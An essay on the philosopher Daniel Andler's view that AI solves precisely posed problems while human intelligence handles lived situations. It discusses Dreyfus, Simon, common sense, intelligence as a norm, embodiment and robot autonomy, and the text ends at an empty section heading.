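# Daniel Andler on intelligence as handling situations, not solving problems

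## Andler and the view that intelligence is problem solving

Daniel Andler, a French philosopher of cognitive science who first trained as a mathematician, argues that artificial and human intelligence do different things. In his view, AI solves problems, precise questions that someone gives it and that in principle have a definite answer, whereas people deal with situations, the concrete circumstances in which a living being finds itself with something at stake. In *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, Andler (2023) calls problem solving only a "secondary mission" of human intelligence (translated from the French). If he is right, a machine that solved every problem a person can solve would still lack what we mean when we call someone intelligent.

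### From model theory to AI, and back again

Andler, born in 1946, was teaching mathematics near Paris by the age of 21. He then went to Berkeley to work on model theory, the branch of logic that studies which mathematical structures satisfy a given set of axioms. Andler's *Academic CV* (2025) lists a doctorate from Berkeley in 1973 and a French doctorate in 1975, both in mathematics.

In a January 2024 interview with Florian Forestier for the *Revue politique et parlementaire*, Andler says his interest in the philosophy of AI began in 1970, through a seminar and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had recently taken a post at Berkeley. During a year in Paris, Dreyfus had discovered phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, and he was using it to criticise the AI programme of the 1950s and 1960s. John Searle, John Haugeland and Charles Taylor all spoke at the seminar.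 The lesson Andler reports is slightly surprising given his later views: showing that a machine cannot think is much harder than he had supposed, and common-sense intuitions are not enough to do it.

The seminar grew into Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Andler co-translated the book and wrote a preface for the French edition, which came out in 1984. That year he met Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and winner of the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, and spoke against Simon's research programme at a colloquium held in Simon's honour at La Grande-Motte. His paper from the colloquium appeared in 1986 under a title that translates as "Artificial intelligence: whose business is it?" Andler still credits Simon with stating and defending the programme clearly.

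By then AI seemed to him to be making little progress, and he moved to cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, neuroscience, linguistics and philosophy. He was drawn partly by connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple neuron-like units that learn from examples. The young Yann LeCun had the office next door, and Andler says he organised the 1985 round table where LeCun met Geoffrey Hinton. Both went on to help build deep learning, the modern form of connectionism. Andler became a professor of philosophy in 1989, and in 2000 the École normale supérieure asked him to create its Department of Cognitive Studies. He returned to AI only in the late 2010s, when its results had begun to impress governments. His some three decades of work on human cognition are relevant here because his thesis is at least as much about people as about machines.

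The dates of the texts matter for what Andler writes about the performance of particular systems. He signed the introduction to the book on 1 August 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Gallimard published it on 4 May 2023. His most recent long statement is *IA, quo vadis ?* (Andler and Khamassi 2025), a chapter written with the roboticist Mehdi Khamassi for a collective volume announced for autumn 2026. They last revised it on 30 October 2025, and there was no sign of it in print by early December 2026. They remark that the latest models they describe will no longer be the latest by the time anyone reads the chapter. The dates matter much less for Andler's claim that solving problems and dealing with situations are different things, because he did not base it on any one system's failures.

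### Thinking as problem solving

At the World Policy Conference, an international affairs forum, Andler (2023) said that the name "artificial intelligence" has covered two projects from the start. One was to build a computer system that thinks as people do. The other was to automate solving as many kinds of problems as possible, from chess and translation to steering a robot. These goals seem separate, and an engineer could care about the second and ignore the first.

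The idea that thinking simply is the ability to solve problems connected them. If so, a fully intelligent system could solve every kind of problem, and each new kind a system can solve brings it nearer to full intelligence. A chess program then counts as part of a mind, and we can measure progress towards a whole one by counting the kinds of problems a system can solve.

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell gave the idea its purest form in the General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s. It represented a problem as a starting state, a goal state and a set of permitted operations. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If that operation could not yet be applied, making it applicable became a subgoal, which the program handled in the same way. The program was called "general" because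 it used the same procedure for a proof in logic as for a puzzle with discs and pegs. But for each new problem, a person had to specify what counted as a state, which moves were legal, and which moves reduced which differences. Andler thinks most of the intelligence goes into this preparatory work, which makes the program's part less impressive on his view.

Andler and Khamassi describe three ways in which AI researchers soon scaled back their general ambition. First, researchers set aside everything that seems to involve an inner life, such as consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's own actions. Second, they gave up on a synthetic intelligence, one indistinguishable from the human kind, because it would also have an inner life. They settled for an ersatz, a substitute that does the same job in most cases. Third, they divided the goal into separate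 tasks and wrote one program for each, which was the change that most affected their daily work.

Even single tasks turned out to be hard. Andler told Forestier that programmers began with "micro-worlds", simplified diagrams of a domain, but solutions that worked there did not extend to the real world. They then tried to extract from human experts the rules they follow. Neural networks that learn from examples later became dominant, and with them researchers dropped the assumption that a machine should manipulate the kind of notions people handle consciously. Andler and Khamassi do not regard these retreats as a defeat, because narrowing the goal let researchers work on problems that turned out to be solvable. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, which earned some of its makers a Nobel prize.

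Around the end of the 1990s, a few researchers took up the general goal again under the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a term with several definitions, three of which Andler distinguishes). They held that Simon and Newell had the right goal but lacked the means to achieve it. Most of the profession considered the goal utopian or a marketing exercise until the successes of deep learning in the 2010s and then the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT could write a poem, plan a physics course and answer questions on any subject, all without a change of program.

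The industry had reversed the third retreat, the restriction to one program per task. But a system that can handle many tasks has human-like intelligence only if human intelligence is the ability to handle many tasks, so describing it that way still assumes that intelligence is problem solving. In his conference talk, Andler split the expectation of imminent AGI into two assumptions. The first is that AI will go on to master every problem the human mind can solve, and the second is that it will then have reached human-level intelligence. He doubted both, but called the first less improbable. After three years of fast progress, the first looks much more plausible than it did in 2023, and his caution about it has held up poorly. The second is a claim about what intelligence is, so solving more problems does not settle it.

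The view that intelligence is problem solving has defenders well beyond AI. Andler told Forestier that he has to fight both AI's optimists and psychologists who persist in treating human intelligence as problem solving. In *Daniel Andler, Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, a review for the *Revue de métaphysique et de morale*, Boisseau (2024) notes that AI has a major split between researchers who want to reproduce human mental processes and those who want to find their own way to the result, but that both camps more or less tacitly agree that intelligence is the capacity to solve problems.

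Boisseau adds that Andler's earlier writings called this view "panproblémisme", roughly the doctrine that everything is a problem. The review gives no reference for the word, but the suspicion behind it is certainly old. Andler's CV lists a 1987 chapter whose title translates as "Problem: a universal key?", a 1993 paper called "Is context a problem?" and a 2000 paper called "The normativity of context". The 1987 chapter seems the most likely source of the term, judging by the titles alone.

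### What Dreyfus had already objected

AI researchers in the 1960s assumed that a machine could behave intelligently if it had enough facts and enough rules for using them. Dreyfus objected that this left the problem of relevance unsolved, since any fact might matter to a decision but almost none do. One of his examples in *What Computers Can't Do* is a bet on a horse race. A program that considered only the usual factors, which are the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition, might do quite well. Occasionally, however, the horse's allergy or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner decides the race. A person who hears about the quarrel sees at once that it bears on the race, without keeping a list of such things to check before each bet.

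Adding a rule about quarrels does not help much, since the possible oddities are unlimited. A rule for picking out the relevant facts does not help much either, because someone has to recognise when it applies, and a further rule for recognising this raises the same difficulty. Dreyfus concluded that people are already involved in a situation, with purposes, a body and habits, and experience things as mattering or not, rather than starting from neutral facts and working out which ones matter.

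Even if all this is true of programs built from explicit rules, it may not apply to systems that learn. A neural network does not consult a list of facts either, and nobody has to write down in advance everything that might be relevant. This may be why Andler did not simply repeat the argument. He told Forestier that Dreyfus had already distinguished problems from situations, and that he himself has tried to radicalise the distinction by showing more clearly why a situation is not a problem and why AI specialists commit a category error when they hope to give a system a sense of the situation. This is a much stronger claim than that rule-based programs cope badly with relevance. It has to hold for any AI system, whatever its design, so the failures of 1960s software are not enough to support it.

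### The two enigmas

The book's subtitle is *la double énigme* (the double enigma), and Andler uses "enigma" to mean something between a mystery and a problem. A mystery is so far beyond us that we cannot imagine solving it, while a problem, in the everyday sense used here, is a task within our reach. An enigma baffles us, but we feel challenged to solve it. Explaining it requires both giving the answer and showing why we were baffled.

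Andler opens with the example of a pregnant dolphin who signals to a researcher that the researcher is pregnant too, which the woman did not know. One explanation would trace a causal chain from the dolphin's echolocation to the communication between the two. A second is that the story seemed impossible because of our ideas about what an animal can detect, understand and convey.

Andler argues that AI can be an enigma even though people build it. He cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico's principle that we know what we make, and says computing is an exception. We know a computer in its smallest details, but once a program is running, its designers cannot always tell whether the output meets their own specification and have to watch what it does.

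The enigma itself is that AI aims to equal human intelligence and constantly improves, yet never seems to get any closer. Andler calls this pattern the "curse of AI". With each advance, researchers seem to discover that intelligence was not where they had expected to find a trace of it. Boisseau calls it a commonplace of the field that a task thought to require intelligence loses that status as soon as a machine performs it. This happened with chess, composing music and holding a conversation.

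Andler answers that the target is a chimera. Intelligence in the human sense is not a definite function, like a mechanical or biological one, that an engineer could install in a machine. This baffles us because intelligence shows itself in each situation through particular capacities, each of which seems within AI's reach. We are then tempted to suppose that intelligence is just the full set of these capacities, and that AI will have it once it has acquired them all.

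A less flattering explanation of the curse is that sceptics name a task as the mark of intelligence, then disown it when a machine succeeds. Simon would presumably have denied that there was anything to explain, since he held that every mastered task brings machines closer to intelligence. The impression that intelligence remains as far off as before already reflects a doubt that it is a collection of solved tasks. Andler therefore can't treat that impression as neutral evidence, and needs independent support for the doubt.

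Human intelligence is the other enigma. Andler rejects the cliché that it is an elusive mystery. He points out that people talk about it all the time, attribute it to one another in different degrees and measure it with tests that have lasted despite criticism. He also denies that cognitive science is on its way to explaining intelligence as it is explaining, for example, depth perception or autobiographical memory. His solution has two steps. First, intelligence is a norm for behaviour, a standard for how well an individual's conduct fits the world that individual lives in, so it is not the kind of thing that could be a process in the head. Second, people mistake intelligence for the sum of the mental faculties because it always works through them, although no single faculty, examined on its own, contains any trace of intelligence.

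The second step would prove little by itself. No single cell of the heart pumps blood, but the heart does. Similarly, a psychologist can agree that neither memory nor attention alone is intelligent and still hold that the whole system is. The first step, if anything, rules out this reply, because a standard for judging conduct is not a product of the system's parts in the way that pumping is. Both solutions thus reject the same picture of intelligence as a repertoire of specialised abilities, each with its own class of problems to solve. To reject that picture, Andler has to say what it leaves out, so he needs an account of situations on which they are not just longer and messier problems.

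## What Andler means by a problem and by a situation

In *Artificial intelligence and human intelligence, with Daniel Andler* (2024), an interview with the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique, Andler defines a problem as a precise question that in principle has "a clear-cut solution", whether or not anyone has found it. Sorting a list alphabetically and finding a winning strategy for draughts are both problems in this sense. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers anything that troubles us, from a leaking tap to loneliness.

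For Andler, a situation is what is happening to someone at a given moment. An English summary of his book describes it as a "call to act", here and now and in a particular context, where acting includes mental acts. In an interview with Renaissance Numérique, he gives the interview itself as an example. The interviewer has asked him something complex and wants a quick answer. He is aware of this, it centres on him, and he has a personal stake in how it goes. He could handle it by adding constraints until he has a definite task, such as finding a very short answer, which he calls problematising the situation. He doesn't have to do this, and could equally have told a story or disputed the question.

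The interview and Boisseau's account of the book together give five differences:

| | Problem | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Someone puts it to an agent | It arises for an agent in the course of living |
| Ambiguity | None | The agent has to work out what matters in it |
| Singularity | The same question can go to anyone, any number of times | It happens once, to one individual |
| Stakes | The solver needs none | Something in it matters to the individual |
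| Success | A satisfactory answer | Conduct that is more or less good, with no objective test |

The stakes are part of a person's situation, not of the problem, which is easy to miss because people often care a great deal about solving a problem. An exam question is the same problem for a candidate whose career depends on it and for a retired teacher who tries it for fun, but their situations differ. A person solving a problem is therefore always in a situation as well.

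Andler is less consistent about who can be in a situation. He told Renaissance Numérique that a situation happens to a conscious human being, but he told Forestier that all biological beings are familiar with situations. The broader version is closer to the book. Boisseau reports that the book includes other animals and defines intelligence as an individual's capacity to adapt to new situations and take charge of them. In *Are artificial intelligence and human intelligence comparable?*, an article by Andler, Amblard and Blangero (2024), Andler says that animals learn to solve the problems that concern them and do not care about general problems without a context. Dealing with a situation can therefore include solving problems, but Andler denies that it consists only of that.

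### An aunt and a family party

One of Andler's examples is the small decision of whether to invite an old aunt to a family party. He says only that it depends on a huge number of considerations, emotions, memories and hopes, and ends in an uncertain decision. Suppose Claire is planning her father's seventieth birthday and notices that she has left her aunt Odile off the list. Odile is 86, lives three hours away and tires easily. She and Claire's father have barely spoken since they sold their mother's house. Odile also took Claire in for a summer when Claire's parents were separating. Nobody has asked Claire a question, but she feels that she can't leave the list as it is.

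She could turn this into a problem in several ways:

- The room holds thirty people. Which guest list fits in the most close relatives? This has an exact answer, and Odile probably makes the list, but it ignores the quarrel.
- Can Odile get there and back in a day, with somewhere to lie down in the afternoon? A timetable and a phone call will settle it. It leaves out whether Odile wants to come and whether Claire's father wants her there.
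- Which choice makes a row at the table least likely? Once Claire has decided what counts as a row, this is a definite question too, and the answer is almost certainly to leave Odile out. But it ignores how Odile would feel about that, and the possibility that this is the last chance for the two of them to make up.

Claire might try to combine all this by giving each consideration a weight and adding up the scores. But she has to choose the weights, and giving reconciliation slightly more weight may reverse the result. She would probably adjust them until the total agreed with what she already thought was right. The list of considerations is also open-ended. Halfway through, she may remember that the party falls on the anniversary of Odile's husband's death.

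Problematising can still be sensible. According to Andler's summary, people often do it because they believe the solution will indicate how best to act. But that belief can be wrong, and a correct solution will not reveal the mistake. Claire can get the train times exactly right and still have asked the wrong question. On Andler's account, AI can help her only after she has formulated a problem.

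Unlike a chess problem, a situation also changes as people act in it. Huang (2026), a Taiwanese sociologist, stresses this in *AI and Human Intelligence*, a review of the book, and connects it with ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday interaction. He borrows an example from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which a teacher keeps handing back a student's work for revision. At first the student assumes that the work isn't good enough and improves it. After several rounds the student decides that the teacher is being difficult, and the same request now means something else. Similarly, if Claire rings her father to sound him out, he will know that she is thinking of inviting Odile, and leaving Odile out becomes a choice that he will notice.

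### Board games and world poverty

Chess fits the definition of a problem very well. The rules fix the legal moves and what counts as winning. Because the game is finite and involves no chance or hidden information, every position is either a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under perfect play. This holds even if nobody ever works out which of these the opening position is. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts, in the standard game on 64 squares, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The winning strategy for draughts that Andler gives as an example therefore does not exist, but whether one existed had a definite answer even before the proof.

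World poverty has no such answer. People call it a problem, and Andler does not mind as long as they realise that they are using "problem" and "solution" loosely. To solve it in his sense, someone would first have to define poverty precisely and objectively. A daily income threshold would do that, and economists could then look for the cheapest way to lift everyone above it. But many people would object that the threshold misses much of what is bad about being poor. Andler expects them to keep disagreeing about solutions too, since poverty depends on thousands of factors.

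Andler told Forestier that one can imagine an AI system drawing up a complete drinking water policy for an African country, and that people might judge such policies excellent, "rightly or wrongly" (translated from the French). He worries that they would then trust the system blindly, which would endanger political debate. In his terms, the system would have solved a precise question about water, and people would have stopped arguing about whether it was the right one.

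Poverty is an awkward example of a situation, though. Andler defines a situation as something an individual lives through, here and now, and world poverty does not happen to anyone in particular. A minister with a budget to divide is in a situation, and so is a family that can't pay the rent. World poverty resembles the question about the aunt only in having no definite solution. The concept seems to contain two ideas, the lived predicament and the question too open to count as a problem, and a case can fit one without the other. Andler asks in the book's eighth chapter whether there are two types of situation. He also said in Martina Bacaro's *Intervista a Daniel Andler*, an interview for the University of Bologna, that he hoped to work out the concept in more detail than he had in the book.

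### "Give me the relevant features"

Someone who builds AI systems might accept all this and offer to automate the formulation of problems too. Andler answers with a short exchange that he imagined for Forestier. In it, he says that people do not need anyone to explain a situation to them. They attend directly to the features that seem relevant, and intelligence consists in doing this. The AI specialist asks for the relevant features and offers to model the action. Andler objects that whoever supplies those features has already done the work of turning the situation into a problem.

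If the specialist asks Claire what matters, she might mention the journey, Odile's health, the quarrel and that summer. A program could probably make a reasonable recommendation from those four. But in choosing them, Claire left out countless other facts about her aunt and saw that an event from decades ago matters for a guest list. She did most of what we would call intelligent before the program started.

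Andler's objection goes further than Dreyfus's objection about relevance, which concerned what programs can do and so could be answered by a better program. Andler's would hold even if the specialist's model never made a mistake, because it concerns what the specialist had to give the model first. He calls this a category error because the specialist treats a description that someone produced by dealing with the situation as the situation itself.

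If the specialist treats choosing the features as another problem, a regress begins. To pose that problem in Andler's strict sense, someone has to specify the candidate features and say what makes a feature relevant. In Claire's case, relevance depends on whether the party is mainly for her father's pleasure or for the good of the family. If the specialist treats that choice as a problem too, someone has to specify the options and the standard for choosing between them, and so on. The regress ends only when someone picks out what matters without first solving a stated problem.

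I think this part of the argument works. People do act, so they must stop the regress somewhere, and intelligence can't consist entirely of answering questions that someone has already made precise. But it doesn't follow that a machine can't stop the regress too. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Simon proposed an account of how people do it. He described an architect who starts with a vague commission for a house. At each step, the architect recalls further requirements and possible designs, and so always has a fairly definite small problem to work on. The architect never has to ask what matters, because the relevant considerations come to mind during the work. Andler could say that recalling a requirement is not solving a problem in his sense. That seems right, but for Simon recall was a mechanical process, so a machine could then do something other than solve problems.

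Neural networks make the difficulty worse. The specialist who asks for a list of features resembles the builder of an expert system, or of an early learning system whose inputs people chose by hand. Developers of deep learning systems usually supply text or pixels, and the network forms its own features during training. Andler himself says in the same interview that such systems rely on an enormous number of correlations that human concepts can't express, so no human can have supplied them.

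He could still point out that people chose the training data and the objective. Predicting the next word of a text is a precise question with a definite answer. But this describes how a system acquired its abilities, and may not describe well what it does with them. Andler told Bacaro that evolution gave us the faculty of dealing with situations. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but nobody concludes that Claire is solving a reproduction problem when she thinks about her aunt.

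Andler has also made both a stronger and a weaker version of the claim that AI can only solve problems. According to Boisseau, Andler argues in the book that it is conceptually impossible for a machine to face a situation. In his World Policy Conference talk, Andler (2023) said only that he did not see how AI as currently conceived could do anything but solve problems. The exchange about relevant features supports the weaker claim, especially for systems whose features people chose. To support the stronger claim, he needs to explain why a machine that picked out what matters by itself would still not be in a situation. Any such explanation would have to come from the other parts of his definition, especially the stakes and the lack of an objective test.

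### Two kinds of common sense

Andler applies the same argument to common sense. AI researchers noticed early on that even for a specialised task, a program needs a general understanding of how things and people behave as well as specialised knowledge. Nobody had thought to supply this understanding because it is so widely shared. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote about the difficulty in 1959, and Andler and Khamassi described it as still unsolved in October 2025.

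Andler told Forestier that "common sense" refers to two things. One is the facts we learn from experience, mostly in our first years, such as that things fall when we let go of them. The other is the ability to approach a situation in a way that normally lets us cope with it, which he compares to a "sense" of situations. He sees no conceptual obstacle to giving a machine the facts, although he notes that many specialists think nobody has managed it. The sense of situations seems to him out of reach for AI, because people would have to identify what matters before they could give it to a machine.

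The usual tests of common sense don't directly measure a feel for situations. Andler and Khamassi cite the question of how long thirty shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take five hours. ChatGPT answered thirty hours. Its training data surely included the fact that shirts dry side by side, so it seems to have failed to apply the fact rather than lacked it. Current models get the question right. But the question has a definite answer, which makes it a problem in Andler's sense, so neither the earlier mistake nor the later success shows whether a model has a feel for situations.

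Another of their examples comes closer. A roboticist wants a robot to move an object as fast as possible, and the robot throws it and breaks it. The roboticist realises that the robot also needs rules against breaking things, bumping into people, unplugging the computers and taking other people's belongings. People who grew up in society never had to spell these rules out, and it is hard to see where the list would end. Andler and Khamassi suggest that the robot should instead learn from its mistakes, using a model of how its actions affect the things and people around it.

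A robot that learned to be careful in this way would not depend on a complete list of rules. But Andler's distinction gives us no way to tell from the robot's behaviour whether it had acquired some feel for situations or just a larger stock of facts. He told Bacaro that the common-sense problem and his notion of a situation are very closely related, and he hoped that a fuller account of situations would help here, among other places.

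### Are new situations just new problems?

Andler and Khamassi also distinguish between solving problems, facing new situations, and identifying new situations or problems. They say that a very obedient person who never sets their own goals can become a highly intelligent "machine" for solving known kinds of problems, and that French engineering schools train people somewhat in this way. Facing new situations takes creativity, curiosity and imagination. To identify a new problem, as people do in science, art and literature, a person has to suspect that it exists, is interesting and differs from known problems.

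This would fit Andler's view well, except that the chapter introduces the middle ability with the phrase "new situations, therefore new problems" (translated from the French). The "therefore" is a mistake on his strict definition. Claire is in a new situation, but it contains no problem until she formulates one. If new situations were just problems nobody had met before, a program that proved an open conjecture in mathematics would be dealing with a new situation, and the distinction between people and AI would depend only on novelty.

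The phrase may be a slip or a compromise between two authors. It comes in a discussion of autonomous robots, which is Khamassi's field, and elsewhere in the chapter they attribute the claim of a fundamental difference to Andler alone. Even so, the phrase suggests that the distinction is hard to maintain once someone describes what a machine would need to cope with the unfamiliar.

The chapter is also more open to the possibility that AI could identify problems than Andler was in 2024, when he told Renaissance Numérique that AI is incapable of problematising. He and Khamassi imagine a benchmark that would test whether an AI system can pose new questions and justify their relevance and originality. They admit that building one is far from straightforward, and that generating questions at random would produce a hopeless number of word sequences. The benchmark would also need a standard of relevance.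 If researchers found an objective one, posing good questions would become a problem in Andler's strict sense, which AI could in principle solve. To keep his 2024 claim, Andler has to maintain that no objective standard exists.

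## Why Andler ties intelligence to norms, a body and autonomy

Andler maintains that there is no objective standard of intelligence, because he considers intelligence a norm for behaviour rather than a thing, a process or a function. On this view, calling someone's behaviour intelligent is more like grading it than describing what went on in their head.

Suppose Claire drives her father to Odile's house for lunch a week before the party, without telling either of them why. Her brother thinks this was clever, because the two can quarrel or make up without thirty guests watching. Her husband thinks it was reckless, because a bad lunch would spoil the party too. One may persuade the other, but no measurement can settle which of them is right. In his English summary of the book, Andler contrasts judging such cases with measuring a piece of string in inches or a cyclist's power in kilowatts. He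 also denies that such judgements are purely subjective, since people debate them by giving reasons and often end up agreeing.

### Correct answers and good conduct

Andler holds that solutions to problems and responses to situations fall under different kinds of norm. He told Renaissance Numérique that once we have checked whether a solution is right, there is nothing left to discuss. If a system follows explicit rules, we can also check that it applied them correctly, which we can't do with systems that learn statistically. What people do in a situation can also be better or worse, but they can always go on discussing how good it was. He calls this second kind of norm strong normativity and finds it in ethics and aesthetics too.

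Ait Kaikai (2025), reviewing Andler's *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* (2023), reports that Andler compares intelligence with cruelty and courage. These words both describe and evaluate. If a man runs into a burning house to fetch his laptop, we can measure the heat with a thermometer, but whether he is brave or foolish depends partly on what was worth the risk. Some answers are still plainly wrong, such as calling him brave if he hadn't noticed the fire.

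Andler had already defended this idea before his book on AI, in *La Silhouette de l'humain* (2016), as part of a "critical naturalism" that welcomes scientific explanations of the mind but doesn't give science the last word. He argued that one central human capacity, behaving appropriately in most real-life circumstances, seems out of reach of such explanations because appropriateness is normative in this strong sense. He therefore isn't appealing to a soul or an extra ingredient in the brain. A neuroscientist might explain every movement Claire made that week without explaining why the lunch was a good idea.

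### What intelligence tests measure

Intelligence doesn't look like a matter for endless discussion, since psychologists have measured it for more than a century with quite stable results. When Ian Deary and colleagues retested 101 people at age 77 on a test they had taken at 11, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.63.

Andler doesn't dispute this stability, which is compatible with intelligence being a norm. Courage is also a fairly stable trait, and a courageous person is someone who can be relied on to act courageously. His point that no single faculty contains any trace of intelligence doesn't help much here, since a test could be measuring how well the faculties work together.

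In their chapter, Andler and Khamassi describe how people use tests. If A solves a task and B doesn't, we call A more intelligent in that instance and predict that A will do better on similar tasks. Critics sometimes doubt the prediction, for example by asking whether people who pass the medical entrance exam become good doctors, but the usual result is just a different exam. The method rests on a folk theory, drawn from everyday experience, about which abilities go together. It holds that nobody consistently succeeds at very hard tasks while consistently failing at very easy ones, except under stress or in similar circumstances. AI systems have shown exactly this pattern, so a high score doesn't justify the same predictions about them as about a person.

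This is a good reason for caution about AI scores, but it doesn't show that human tests measure something other than intelligence. To show that, Andler also needs the point that test questions are problems in his strict sense, with an answer key. A test can measure a stable ability to solve problems, and that ability can help people handle situations, without being the standard for handling them well. Similarly, a large vocabulary may predict good writing, but we don't judge a novel by counting its different words. A psychologist could reply that "intelligence" is the name of the measured ability. Part of the dispute would then be about a word, but it would still be unclear whether problem solving covers everything we admire in intelligent conduct.

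### An animal and its world

If intelligence is a standard for judging conduct, it is not obvious why we can't apply it to a machine. People already argue about whether a chatbot's advice was wise, much as they do about a friend's. Developers also train models on such judgements. Andler told Forestier that after a language model has learned to predict text, it can be trained further on human feedback, and that relatively few cases improve its performance considerably. A machine can therefore learn to behave in ways that people judge to be good, even without an objective test.

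Andler's answer has to come from the other half of his definition, the relation between an individual and its world. Boisseau reports that Andler defines intelligence biologically, as characteristic of animals, and connects situations with the *Umwelt*. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used this German word for the environment as it exists for a particular organism, given its senses, needs and abilities. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells the butyric acid that mammals give off, then drops and uses warmth and touch to find a place to feed. The tick's Umwelt does not include the colours of the meadow around it. On this view, an animal is in a situation because some things around it are good or bad for it.

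Andler treats dealing with situations as something animals do in general, dolphins included, but writes that intelligence "in the human sense" can belong only to a human being (translated from the French). The qualification "in the human sense" makes these claims mostly compatible. If intelligence is a standard for how well an individual fits its own world, the standard varies with the world. A dolphin can deal intelligently with a dolphin's situations, but it can't be intelligent in the way Claire is, because it has no guest lists to draw up.

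On this reading, the claim about human beings excludes dolphins as firmly as computers, so it can't show that dolphins or AI lack intelligence altogether. A machine with its own Umwelt might have a machine's intelligence. To rule this out, Andler has to show that being alive matters for intelligence, which is a stronger claim than that computers aren't human.

Calling intelligence a norm is also in some tension with calling it a capacity, as Andler does in his biological definition. The two may be compatible if animals have a capacity to cope and the norm is the standard for how well they use it, much as being able to sing differs from singing well. But then the capacity is something in the animal that cognitive science has to explain and that an engineer could perhaps copy.

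### A body with something to lose

Andler told Renaissance Numérique that a person uses their whole body, which has a history, to cope with a situation. Living in that body makes us afraid of losing it, and this fear drives us to develop the intelligence to preserve it. He also includes emotional and social skills in intelligence. Emotion can guide reasoning in the situations that social beings constantly meet, though people once saw it mainly as an obstacle. Emotion probably connects survival to Claire's guest list, which isn't a matter of life and death. She feels uneasy about leaving Odile out, and that is how she notices it would be wrong.

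According to Ait Kaikai, Andler counts these affects among the ingredients of human intelligence that AI lacks. Engineers can make a chatbot recognise and express emotions, but making it feel them is much harder. The review connects AI's lack of a body with its lack of a self, which leaves nobody for whom the situation could go badly.

Andler told Forestier that coupling an AI to a robot would not make it an organism, because the AI's link to the robot would lack the "affective, vital" dimension of his own link to his body (translated from the French). Forestier then asked about a robot that developed itself as an organism does. Andler answered that the distance between real and artificial biology is infinite and that some results seem to indicate that silicon-based life is impossible, though he admitted he hadn't kept up with the research.

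Andler was more hopeful when he spoke to Bacaro. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed starting with a robot and letting cognitive functions grow out of its physical interactions, instead of first designing an abstract intelligence to control it. Andler called this approach very promising and recommended Khamassi's work. He also predicted that artificial life and AI would come together within thirty years. This makes his objection to robots seem less conceptual. If robots fall short because they lack a metabolism or a stake in their own survival, researchers in artificial life could at least try to supply it. To maintain that a machine facing a situation is conceptually impossible, he would have to say that whatever they succeeded in making was no longer a machine.

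### The maze

In Khamassi's field, the body has a more practical role. Andler and Khamassi argue that a system can't handle every task involving information unless it has also mastered some physical ones. They imagine asking ChatGPT whether a man 1.90 metres tall and weighing 120 kilos can carry a solid wooden table for eight by himself, with a ten-litre pot of water on it. Besides needing the strength to lift the table, he would have to keep it level, which is hard when holding a long object by the middle, so the pot will probably spill.

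They propose that robots learn such things by acting and recording the effects, which roboticists call learning a world model. Robots with different experience or different bodies, such as a humanoid and a robot with flapping wings, will learn different models. Such a model is close to an Umwelt, except that it includes only senses and possible actions, not needs. A robot can also use its model to predict the consequences of its actions. For example, if it is about to switch off the laboratory lights to save energy, it can foresee that this will annoy people still at work, and leave their lights on.

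Their example of a maze shows why such learning takes some autonomy. In evolutionary robotics, researchers test a generation of robots, keep the best and vary their programs to make the next generation. Suppose a programmer knows that the exit is in the north but doesn't know the way there. The programmer would naturally score each robot by its distance to the exit. But if the only route first runs a long way south, this scoring eliminates the robots on the right track.

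The remedy is a bonus for trying a path that no robot has taken before, or one unlike earlier paths. Suppose a robot stuck in a northern dead end is 2 metres from the exit, and one exploring the south is 15 metres away. If a robot's score is minus its distance from the exit, the first scores −2 and beats the second, which scores −15. With a bonus of 20 for a new path, the second scores 5 and survives, and its descendants can explore further until one finds the corridor leading back north. Andler and Khamassi conclude that robots have to be curious, and so partly autonomous, to acquire new knowledge and skills.

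The robots do more than follow instructions, because they move away from their goal and find a route that nobody described to them. But the programmer chose the exit as the goal and noticed that the first score was bad, so the example fits Andler's account of who does the problematising. The chapter distinguishes this derived autonomy from original autonomy, in which an agent sets its own ends. An "autonomous" submarine chooses its path through a wreck, but its operator decided to send it there. A chess robot may decide to recharge its battery and practise handling the pieces before a game, but it isn't free to watch instead of playing.

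The two authors disagree about what this means for AGI. They agree that lessons from autonomous robotics would bring AI closer to it, but add that one of them, almost certainly Andler, finds it implausible that AI will ever reach it. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, Andler says that expecting steady progress on problems to lead to human-like or human-level AGI "is based on an illusion". Khamassi seems to see autonomy as something researchers can add by degrees. Andler can welcome each addition as better engineering while denying that it brings the machine any closer to having a life of its own.

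### Sixty-one episodes out of a hundred

Robots have improved since the two wrote their chapter. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

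The models did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. So these results still show the uneven profile that Andler and Khamassi described, with the order of difficulty roughly the reverse of what it is for humans.

The test measures whether a model can turn a stated goal into movements, learn from a little practice and cope with changed surroundings. These abilities matter for Khamassi's argument about physical learning, though success in a simulator may not carry over to a real kitchen. The test has little bearing on Andler's claim, because the testers chose the goal and the criterion for every task. In the watering task, for instance, every pot must receive at least 60 millilitres, with no more than 20% spilled. A robot that noticed a waterlogged plant and left it alone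 would fail. Nothing in the room matters to the robot either, even if it scores a perfect 100.

### Docile tools

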